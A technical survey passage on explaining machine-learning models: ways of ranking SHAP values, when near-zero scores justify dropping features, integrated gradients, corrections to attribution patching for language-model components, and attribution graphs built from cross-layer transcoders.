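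### Ranking the same scores in four ways

Okeson and colleagues compared four ways of summarizing a feature's SHAP values: the mean absolute value, the full range, the "typical range" between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the share of people for whom the feature was among the top three. They applied these to a mortality model trained on NHANES data and to a model that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, trained on the Adult dataset from the 1994 US census.

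In the Adult model, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours were in the top three for 34%, although their average score was much lower (0.43 against 0.73). In the mortality model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count had a large typical range. The white cell count therefore mattered for a sizeable group, while the red cell count's large range may have come from a few outliers.

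In a similar example from the SHAP software documentation, on the *scatter plot* page, age ranks first on the Adult data by mean absolute SHAP value, but capital gain ranks first by both the maximum and the 95th percentile. According to the *beeswarm plot* page, the default order gives more weight to broad average effects than to rare, large ones.

Each alternative has a weakness. One faulty record can determine the range. The typical range excludes effects on fewer than 5% of people, so it is zero for B in the invented example. Counting top-three places doesn't measure how far ahead the leading features are.

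Okeson and colleagues then showed seven of the developers the usual ranking, followed by all four rankings. Several used differences between the rankings to start debugging. One noticed that some patients had an implausibly low recorded diastolic blood pressure, below 20. Participants became less certain that they understood the model. The researchers wanted this effect because the first ranking had made participants overconfident. However, participants worried about the extra time.

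The researchers recommend letting developers compare several rankings. They also recommend more work on how to present the rankings efficiently before common tools adopt the idea. The study supports this only modestly, because it had seven participants and did not measure whether their final conclusions were more accurate.

### Is it safe to drop a feature with a score near zero?

A feature with a SHAP value of zero for every person in the data can still affect the predictions. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) prove this in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, using two features whose observed values form a ring. Their function varies with the first feature around the ring, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on it.

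A smaller example can be checked by hand. Let

f = x1·(1 − 4·x2²)

and suppose the data contain only four kinds of case, all equally common.

| Case (x1, x2) | Output | SHAP value of x1 | SHAP value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output equals x1 in every case, but the average score of x1 is zero. An analyst who dropped x1 could not tell the first case from the second.

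The problem comes from averaging over combinations that never occur. To find the average output when only x1 = 1 is known, the software pairs that value with every observed value of x2. Half of these are 1 or −1, where the formula gives −3, so the average is −1. Adding x1 first lowers the output from 0 to −1, while adding it after x2 = 0 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the two contributions cancel.

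This applies to interventional SHAP, the common version that lets unknown features vary independently of the known ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built their function with a linear program, so it shows that this behavior is possible but not how common it is in trained models. They note that other researchers have exploited the same weakness to make an unfair algorithm look fair.

To fix this, they shuffle every column of the data separately before calculating and averaging the scores. The shuffled data include combinations such as (1, 1), where x1 has a SHAP value of −2, so x1's mean absolute score rises from 0 to 0.5. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero at every combination the shuffling could produce, the model does not depend on that feature at any of them. These combinations include the real data, so the feature is safe to remove.

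For scores that are small but not zero, the guarantee is weaker. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, there are d features, and the mean absolute score on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, then some function without the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below

d²·ε

A similar bound with an extra error term holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular method for approximating SHAP values, even when the approximation is poor.

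The bound is too loose for most practical decisions. Always predicting 0.5 gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25. With the 79 features of the mortality data, ε would have to be below 0.00004 for the bound to improve on that. The bound also applies only to the average error on shuffled data, and the error on the real data could be larger if shuffling rarely produces realistic combinations.

Even a good approximation to the model doesn't show whether a feature helps predict the real outcome. If ten nearly identical features share one effect equally, each gets a tenth of the credit. All ten could then fall below a cutoff, and dropping them together would lose the whole effect. In Qiu and colleagues' five-year model, body mass index ranked only 56th, but arm circumference, which carries similar information, ranked fourth.

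Qiu and colleagues sensibly repeated a cycle of removing the five lowest-ranked features, retraining the model and checking its accuracy. Retraining meant that credit could shift from the removed features to the remaining ones. When a person who died within five years was paired with a survivor, a model with 20 features still gave the person who died a higher risk in 89% of pairs, and in 88% on data from a later period.

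High scores can also mislead. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) shows that some global Shapley methods give credit to a feature the model never uses, because it is correlated with one the model does use. Removing the unused feature would not change the predictions. Sarpong and Commey treat selecting features as a separate decision from scoring them, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen. Bhattacharjee and colleagues themselves say that better methods exist for removing features. Retraining the model without a feature directly tests whether it can be removed.

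### Same predictions, different models

Scores depend on the model as well as on location. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) gives the example of two linear regressions trained on two identical features. One uses the lasso penalty, which puts all the weight on one feature, and the other uses the ridge penalty, which divides it equally. Suppose the fitted models are 2·x1 and x1 + x2. They make the same prediction for everyone, but x1 gets all the credit in the first model and half in the second. Both models have constant slopes, so the difference in credit does not come from location.

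*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, March 2026) measured such disagreement across 24 datasets. The study trained four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression on each dataset, then compared SHAP values for the cases where all five models predicted the same class. In the analysis covering 20 datasets, 76.8% of model pairs differed in at least one of their top three features, but only 8.0% had no top-three feature in common.

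The Adult data gave a more extreme result. Among 200 people for whom XGBoost (a boosted-tree model) and logistic regression predicted the same income class, the top three features differed in 99.5% of cases. The top features were mainly marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could therefore reach different conclusions from the two explanations.

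In this study, two models make "the same prediction" if they choose the same class, even if one gives a person a 51% chance of a high income and the other 99%. The models being compared are therefore different functions, and their SHAP values can differ. If two models gave identical outputs for every possible input, their exact SHAP values would also be identical, as long as the baseline and method were the same.

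The rank correlation between SHAP scores averaged 0.68 for two tree models and 0.42 for a tree model and logistic regression. Part of this gap may also come from how the scores were calculated. The tree models' scores came from TreeSHAP and the logistic regression's from KernelSHAP, and the two methods can treat missing features differently. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for all the models, on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. The paper attributes this to LIME's linear approximation, but using a single method could also have contributed.

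In a control experiment, XGBoost models trained with different random seeds agreed perfectly. This is weak evidence that training randomness doesn't matter, because XGBoost's default settings don't use random sampling, so a new seed probably reproduced the same model. Neural networks, whose training does depend on the seed, had an average correlation of only 0.55 with one another.

Thackshanaramana also argues that the gap between tree and linear models disappears only if the true relationship has no interactions. That can't be right in general, since a tree model can learn an additive curve such as x² and a linear model cannot. In Lundberg and colleagues' simulations, the outcome depended only on age and body mass index, but a linear model gave more weight to irrelevant features as the relationship became more curved. Some models therefore disagree because one fits badly, and checking the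 fit can help decide between them. Other disagreements, such as the lasso and ridge example, cannot be settled with the same data.

Analysts sometimes combine rankings from several models into a consensus, as *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) does with logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) compares averaging the models' importance scores with averaging their predictions first and then measuring importance. Averaging scores reduces random variation but leaves the individual models' errors in place, so averaging predictions first is often better for learning about the world. Neither average can replace a deployed model's own scores when auditing that model.

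### What a ranking is good for, and what to report with it

A mean absolute SHAP ranking is still a quick way to see which features a model uses broadly. It can reveal that a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as a patient identification number, and help an analyst choose which features to examine first. Analysts can also compare rankings from different datasets to see whether a pattern recurs. Qiu and colleagues trained a second five-year model on data from the UK Biobank, a British health study, and compared the 51 features that both datasets contained. The two models had 14 of their top 20 features in common.

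The ranking does not give the direction of each feature's effect or a measure of uncertainty. *φ-Table* (2025) therefore uses it only to choose features, then fits a simpler statistical model to describe their effects.

The most useful addition is a high percentile of each feature's absolute scores, chosen to match the smallest group the analyst cares about. In the invented example, B's importance shows up at the 99th percentile but not at the 95th. The share of people for whom a feature ranks in the top three shows whether a high average reflects a common effect or a few large ones. A plot of SHAP values against the feature's own values shows the direction of its effect, and vertical spread at a given value is a sign of interactions. None of this requires new SHAP calculations.

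Ranking features separately for each subgroup shows where their importance changes, as the importance of blood pressure does with age. SHAP can draw separate bars for men and women, or use a decision tree to find groups with different scores. Scores also depend on the comparison group, as with the bank customer in the previous section. Among the 2% of people with feature B, its average score is 2.50 when they are compared with the whole population, but zero when they are compared only with one another, because they all have the feature.

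## Components of a language model: the slope at one point and the effect of a full change

The comparison point also matters when a score comes from a slope. Take a function that rises steeply and then levels off:

f = 1 − e^(−5x)

From x = 0 to x = 1, the output rises by 0.993. The slope is 5·e^(−5x), which falls from 5 at x = 0 to 0.034 at x = 1. Multiplying the slope by the distance of 1 therefore gives an estimated rise of 5 if the slope is measured at x = 0, about five times the actual rise, and 0.034 if it is measured at x = 1, about 1/29 of the actual rise. Engineers call this levelling off saturation. It is common in neural networks because many of their units have response curves with flat sections.

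### From gradients to integrated gradients

Researchers met this problem when they tried to explain image classifiers, whose features are pixels. Early methods, such as that of Simonyan and colleagues in 2013, used the gradient of a label's score to find the pixels that affect it most. A common variant multiplied each slope by the pixel's value, as one might multiply a coefficient by its feature in a linear model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simple case where this fails. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays there. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets no credit, although changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

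Methods such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid the flat sections by using finite differences from a baseline instead of slopes as they work back through the network layer by layer. The chain rule combines slopes across layers, but it does not generally hold for finite differences, so two networks that give identical outputs for every input can get different attributions.

Sundararajan and colleagues kept the true slopes and averaged them along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

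IG_i = (x_i − x′_i)·∫₀¹ [slope in x_i at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

These scores are integrated gradients. In the first example, the slope averages 0.993 between 0 and 1, so x gets a score of 0.993. In practice, the software averages the slopes at 20 to 300 points. The scores for all features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. A single feature's score is therefore the whole finite change, and when there are several features, the slopes along the path determine each one's share.

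The result depends on the baseline. The table gives the scores for the first section's function, x1² + x1·x2, at the input (2, 1), where the output is 6.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 2 |

A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline scores zero, however steep the surface is. If the baseline is a black image, a common choice, black pixels score zero even when the object in the picture is black. Sarpong and Commey list other baselines, including the average input, random training examples and a blurred copy of the image. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) regards an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes clear what the scores measure. It also warns that a system's average state may never occur, and that the path may cross states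 with no physical meaning.

The scores also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. Starting from (0, 0), changing x1 before x2 gives scores of 4 and 2, while the opposite order gives 6 and 0. Integrated gradients use a straight line, the only single path that always gives equal scores to features with identical roles and values. Shapley values average over all the orders, and the two methods can disagree. For the function min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

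*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several later methods that choose other paths. Some avoid regions of high curvature, some gradually sharpen a blurred image, and some use a generative model to stay close to realistic inputs. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages the scores over many baselines along the straight line. The scores then add up to the model's output for the input minus the average output along the line, rather than minus the output at the original baseline. With evenly spread baselines, the score in the saturation example falls from 0.993 to 0.192.

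### Replacing one component's activation

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each of its layers contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons called an MLP. In this section, the features are these components. A component's value, called its activation, is one number for a neuron and a list of numbers for a head.

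*Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) uses a standard test in which the model has to identify who receives something. The prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right answer is Mary. In a contrasting prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is John. The output M is the model's raw score, or logit, for "Mary" minus its logit for "John".

Activation patching measures how much one component contributes to the difference. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the original prompt again, replaces one component's activation a with its value a′ from the contrasting prompt, and lets the later layers recalculate. With δ = a′ − a, the effect is

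Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

This is the effect of a finite change, and it needs a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching instead multiplies the gradient at a by the same change:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a)·δ

Two forward runs and one backward pass give this estimate for all components at once. For the attention heads of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimates a speedup of about 30,000 times. The price is the error of any linear approximation:

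Δ − Δ̂ = ½·δᵀHδ + remainder

Here H is the Hessian of M with respect to this component's activation. If H changes smoothly as the activation changes by δ, the remainder is at most proportional to the cube of the size of δ. Halving the change therefore cuts the second-order term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth. This fits Nanda's finding that the estimates were good for the outputs of single heads but bad for the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to.

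Kramár and colleagues found two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation. An attention head distributes its attention over the text with weights that add up to 1, and changing how well one token matches moves that token's weight along a logistic curve. If a weight is 0.99 and the replacement lowers its log odds by 6, the weight falls to 0.20, but extrapolating from the slope at 0.99 gives 0.93. They correct for this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

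The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises M by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through a later layer. If the gradient overstates the decrease by 25%, the estimate is zero instead of 0.2. Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute estimates, so the two effects cannot cancel in every estimate.

### Where does the error come from?

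Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, conclude that most of the error comes from curvature in the later network, not in the component itself. Across three model families, the second derivative of M was 2 to 66 times as large as that of a neuron's own response curve, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

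This comparison leaves something out. If u(z) is the output of a neuron with input z, and g gives M as a function of that output, then

second derivative of M in z = g″·(u′)² + g′·u″

The neuron's own curvature, u″, affects M only through its product with g′, the slope of the later network, which differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron. So u″ could correlate poorly with the total even if it caused most of the error.

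When attribution patching is applied to a neuron's input, most of the error probably comes from the neuron's own curve. Replacing the input has the same true effect as replacing the output with the corresponding value, because the later layers receive the same number either way. Yet in Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, the median error of attribution patching is 35% for neuron inputs and only 4% for neuron outputs. For attention heads, Zhang and Wang patched the output, so any curvature must come later in the model and their conclusion holds.

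Their correction works in both cases because it uses the second derivative of M itself. It adds the second-order term to the estimate:

corrected estimate = Δ̂ + ½·δᵀHδ

An extra backward pass gives the product Hδ without calculating the whole Hessian. The same quantity provides a reliability score, the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2·|Δ̂|)

A score near 0 means curvature hardly changes the estimate, while a score near 1 means curvature could double the estimate or cancel it. In a sample of 3,600 components from Pythia-410M, 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half scored above 0.3. Only 36% of all estimates scoring above 0.3 were that far off, so the score is more useful for choosing which estimates to check than for determining which are wrong.

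### Why one second-order step may not be enough

In the saturation example, going from x = 1 back to 0 is a step of −1. The slope at x = 1 is 0.034 and the second derivative is −0.168, so the first-order estimate is −0.034, the second-order term is −0.084, and their sum is −0.118. The true change is −0.993. The reliability score of 2.5 correctly flags the first-order estimate as unreliable, but adding the second-order term recovers little of the missing effect, because both derivatives are small at x = 1 and the steep part of the curve is too far away to affect them.

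The corrected estimate is worse for a change from 0 to 1. The slope gives a rise of 5 and the second-order term subtracts 12.5, so the result is −7.5, which has the wrong sign.

Zhang and Wang therefore divide the change into K equal steps and recalculate the derivatives at the start of each step. The table shows the result for the saturation example.

| Method | From 1 to 0 | From 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
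| Slope only | −0.034 | 5.000 |
| One second-order step | −0.118 | −7.500 |
| Two steps | −0.500 | −0.676 |
| Five steps | −0.867 | 0.786 |
| Ten steps | −0.957 | 0.947 |
| True change | −0.993 | 0.993 |

Once the steps are small, doubling their number cuts the error to roughly a quarter. Integrated gradients needs only the slopes. Averaging the slopes at the midpoints of ten equal intervals gives a change of 0.983 in either direction and takes about as much computation as five second-order steps, so the second derivatives are not worth computing on this curve.

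### Results on models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on attention heads, using activation patching as the reference. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The contrasting prompt swaps the names in the "names" task and replaces one token with a random one in the "facts" task.

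| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M), names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
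| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

The error depends more on the task than on the size of the model. On Pythia-410M, the error more than doubles with one step, which overshoots as in the saturation example, and using five steps removes this increase. With the same amount of computation, five steps and integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and five steps did better on the other two.

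More steps do not always help. With enough points, integrated gradients along one head's path must equal the measured effect, but on Pythia-410M the error was still 18% with 35 points. On Gemma-2-2B's facts, the two multi-step methods agree closely with each other but not with the measurements. The remaining error there probably has a cause other than curvature, such as a difference in how the experiment calculated the estimates and the measured effects.

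One second-order step takes about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching. For the larger models it took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task, while integrated gradients for every head separately would take about 25 GPU-days. The step is fast partly because it calculates Hδ for all components together, but this can include interactions between components in each one's estimated effect. If M = a1·a2 and both activations go from 0 to 1, replacing either one alone has no effect, but the method assigns half of the joint second-order term to each.

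Zhang and Wang also propose correcting only the components that the reliability score flags. In one test on GPT-2, this kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But computing the score already requires δᵀHδ, and the one-step correction then takes only a single addition. The score is more useful for choosing which components to correct with several steps or measure directly.

Better estimates can change which components a researcher includes in a circuit, the set of components that together produce a behaviour. In the names task, one of GPT-2's 144 heads, which detects repeated words, has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, while one second-order step gives 0.404 and ranks it 12th. The corrected scores identify all of the top 20 heads, up from 95%. The overall ranking hardly changes, so the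 benefit is mostly near the cutoff for inclusion. In another task, where GPT-2 must complete a later year, five steps raise the overlap with the true top five from 70% to 83%.

### Measuring a few components exactly

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) presents a method that uses no second derivatives. It relies on the observation that, on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. The researcher uses activation patching to measure a small sample of components, chosen evenly from those with large and small estimates, and adds the median error in the sample to every unmeasured component's estimate. The researcher uses the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

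On Gemma-2-9B, with 256 measurements among the 14,336 neurons of a layer, the average error was 17 to 26% lower than when the same computing time was used only to measure the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, since shifting the estimates by the median error of the largest components alone made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

The gain helps estimate many small effects accurately, but it hardly matters for finding the neurons with the largest effects. Both approaches identified nearly all of the ten largest effects, and the total remaining error was about 1% of the total effect.

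Zhang and colleagues measure the typical error in each component's estimate on some earlier prompts, then use it to correct the component's average estimate over many new prompts. On factual completion, this lowered the error of the averages by 75% and 79% in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The correction needed no measurements on the new prompts, but where it helped, it took 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the computation it required. On the names task, it raised one model's error by 52%. The earlier measurements covered only components with large estimates, so the errors found may not have been typical.

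### Other remedies

Some methods change how the gradient passes through the network. GIM, by Joakim Edin and colleagues, adjusts the backward pass through the attention weights. Zhang and Wang compared methods on Pythia-410M heads and found a median error of 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for Kramár and colleagues' method, 2.6% for GIM and 1.0% for one second-order step. But for the heads with the largest effects, GIM was worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Edin and colleagues designed GIM for a different goal, finding connections in circuits. RelP, from 2025, replaces the gradients with the coefficients of relevance propagation, the older method for image classifiers.

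A faster form of integrated gradients moves all components at once towards the contrasting prompt. The computation it needs does not grow with the number of components, but each component's score then includes its interactions with the other components.

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn the scores by training. At each step they choose a random number k, keep roughly the k highest-scoring components at their normal values, and move the others towards their values from the contrasting prompt. They then adjust the scores to preserve the original output. After one training step, the scores are on average equivalent to a form of integrated gradients, and further training moves them away from it.

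The method has the highest score on a public benchmark for finding circuits, 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark tests how well a set of components preserves a behaviour when the others are replaced, so a component that contributes only in combination with others can score highly. A high score is therefore not evidence that the method estimates the effect of replacing one component more accurately than the second-order correction does.

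### Is the full replacement the right reference?

All the corrections above use activation patching as the ground truth. Activation patching gives the exact effect of one replacement, which depends on the contrasting prompt. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that this prompt "essentially defines the task". In its study of multiple-choice questions, one kind of contrasting prompt changes the symbol of the correct answer and another changes the content.

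In the names example, a component that recognises English text or the need for a name has nearly the same activation on both prompts. Its δ is close to zero, so both methods give it a score close to zero, like the black pixel. Nanda notes that the example also misses components that track the order of the names, because John comes before Mary in both prompts. A contrasting prompt that reverses the order could reveal them. Scores from one pair of prompts don't show whether the same components matter on others.

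Researchers can also replace an activation with zero or its average value, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recommends values from a related prompt because they are more realistic, although they require suitable pairs of prompts. The choice also affects the accuracy of attribution patching. In the names task, using values from another prompt instead of zeros lowered its median error from 13% to 5% on GPT-2 but raised it from 9% to 13% on Pythia-410M.

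The direction of the replacement can reverse the result. Suppose two components each have an activation of 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting prompt. The table shows the effect of replacing just one of them.

| | Both needed: M = a·b | Either is enough: M = a + b − a·b |
|---|---|---|
| Original run, one goes from 1 to 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Contrasting run, one goes from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |

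Attribution patching gives exactly the same numbers, and a second-order correction would not change them, because both formulas are linear in each component when the other stays fixed. The first row shows whether a component is necessary, and the second whether it is sufficient. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model. Different quantities determine whether patching in a component is enough to flip a decision and whether removing it would do so, and neither quantity limits the other.

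Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also warn about the choice of output measure. If the logit difference is 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the contrasting one, a patch that only removes the model's preference between the names brings it to 0. That counts as half of the full effect, although the component may carry no information about who received the bag. The output scale also affects how accurate the approximation is. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, attribution patching had an error of 33% for logits and 41% for log probabilities, which have extra curvature because logits are converted into probabilities.

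Sometimes the slope reveals a component that full replacement does not. In GPT-2, some heads copy the right name into the answer, and backup heads take over if one of them fails. Completely replacing one of the copying heads may therefore barely change the output, while the gradient, which measures only the effect of a slight change, can still be large. Nanda regards the inaccuracy of attribution patching as partly an advantage here, because it flags a head that takes part in the behaviour. To confirm the head's role, a researcher has to replace it and its backups together.

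## Features inside a language model: influence on one prompt and connections across all prompts

A single attention head or neuron in a language model can take part in many unrelated tasks, so researchers often look for units that correspond more closely to concepts. In this section, a feature is a learned direction in the model's internal activations that is active on few inputs. One feature might be active only on mentions of Michael Jordan, and another only where the next word should name a sport.

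A feature that determines a model's answer to one prompt may have no effect on its answer to another. Researchers have tried to describe both a feature's influence on a single prompt and its connections across all prompts.

### Building a graph for one prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, present a method from the AI company Anthropic. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the language model's MLP blocks. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer:

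activation = JumpReLU(encoder · residual stream)

The encoder is the direction the feature detects. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds the feature's threshold and otherwise returns 0. An active feature multiplies its activation by learned output directions called decoders and adds the results to the imitated MLP output in its own layer and every later one. Training penalizes both errors in this imitation and feature activity, so few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active per token.

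Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model that is only a rough copy of the original. For a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's half the time on a test set that excluded the easiest predictions.

To study one prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and freeze the attention patterns and the residual stream's normalization factors at their values on that prompt. The local replacement model then exactly reproduces every activation and output of the original model on the prompt.

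An attribution graph shows how its features affect one another. If a_s is the activation of feature s, then

edge from s to t = a_s·w_st

The weight w_st adds up all the direct routes from s's decoders to t's encoder, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. These routes are now linear, so the edges into t, including those from the input tokens and the error terms, add up exactly to the number that is compared with t's threshold.

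This linearity holds only for the one prompt. If a head gives a token an attention weight of 0.8 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, the same activation has eight times as much effect through that head on the first prompt. The error terms also differ between prompts. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the local replacement model is identical to the original only on the given input.

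Even on that input, an edge may not match the true slope, because changing a feature can also change the attention. Suppose a feature with activation x sends x·A(x) to the next feature, where the attention weight A(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At x = 1, the edge is 0.73, which equals the whole signal, but the slope is 0.93. Doubling x raises the signal to 1.76, while the graph predicts 1.46. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze attention in their intervention experiments, so those experiments would not reveal this kind of error.

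To score a feature's importance on the prompt, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. A path's strength is the product of its edges, and a feature's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If A is the table of rescaled edges, the total over paths of every length is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If a feature supplies half the input of a second feature, and the second supplies 40% of the output's input, that path adds 0.2 to the first feature's influence score. Because the score ignores whether contributions are positive or negative, a feature can score high even when its paths cancel out.

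For pairs of features, the influence of the first on the second had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured change in the second's activation when the first was switched off. One layer after a perturbation, the local replacement model's response was similar to the original model's, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. The researchers also could not trace why the model refused a disguised request for malware, because nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms.

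### Explaining where attention goes

Freezing attention leaves part of the computation unexplained. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues found that this omission makes the graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

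Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the method to attention. A head's attention score combines the activations at the token that receives information, called the query, with those at the token that supplies it, called the key. Writing both as sums of features and multiplying out gives

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ·bⱼ·(vᵢ′Wvⱼ) + bias and error terms

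Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of query feature i and key feature j, vᵢ and vⱼ are their directions, and W comes from the head's weights. Each term is an interaction between a query feature and a key feature.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copied the name responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the key side of these heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". They had to intervene on 3 to 10% of all heads, possibly because other heads compensate when one stops attending.

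The score for one token does not fully explain the attention pattern, because the attention a token receives also depends on the scores of other tokens. In this extension, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoder with features of the residual stream at every layer to separate the heads' contributions. The drawback is that attributions through the MLPs are no longer linear and may be even more specific to the prompt.

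### Connections that are the same on every prompt

One part of an edge does not involve attention at all. It runs straight along the residual stream, and its strength comes only from the weights:

V_st = (sum of s's decoders for the layers before t) · (t's encoder)

Ameisen and colleagues call this a virtual weight. Like a coefficient in a linear regression, it is the same for every input, and the prompt determines only the activation a_s that multiplies it. In principle, calculating V for every pair of features would map the model's direct connections without running the model on any text.

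Interference makes this map hard to read. The transcoder has millions of features, far more than the residual stream has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. For example, three vectors of length 1 in a plane can be at most 120° apart, where each pair has a dot product of −0.5. A layer that should only pass on three such features has a virtual weight of 1 from each feature to itself, but also −0.5 to each of the others. If the features are never active together, the −0.5 has no effect, because it only pushes an inactive feature further below its threshold.

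Interference can also produce large weights. In the 18-layer model, many of the largest virtual weights of a feature for naming games had no clear connection with games. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a small artificial model twice from different random starts in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. The useful connections were positive both times, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not separate them. Avoiding interference was Anthropic's main reason for studying one prompt at a time.

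Ameisen and colleagues try to filter out interference by weighting each connection by how strongly the two features are active together in a dataset:

weighted connection = V_st·E[a_s·a_t]/E[a_t]

They call this target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. The fraction is the average activation of s, with more weight on tokens where t is strongly active. The table gives an invented example with two possible sources for one target. The target's activation is always 1 when it is active.

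| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 5 | 0.5 |
| Average activation with target active, dataset 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted connection, dataset 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average activation with target active, dataset 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted connection, dataset 2 | 5 | 1 |

Source A's large weight is interference in the first dataset, but it is the stronger connection in the second. Rescaled regression coefficients depend on the dataset in the same way.

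Weighting made many more of the game feature's top connections interpretable. But some pairs with extremely small virtual weights moved near the top because they are often active together, so the ranking relies heavily on the dataset. The method also misses suppression, such as when features for well-known people in Claude 3.5 Haiku switch off features that represent being unable to answer. If one feature suppresses another so that they are never active together, their weighted connection is zero, however important the suppression is.

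### Adding 36 and 59

Restricting the analysis to a narrow task can also reduce interference. Ameisen and colleagues did this with addition, starting from a graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". The graph has three parallel paths. One computes the last digit, and the other two estimate the size of the sum, at moderate and low precision. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup" feature for that pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The paths then combine to give 95.

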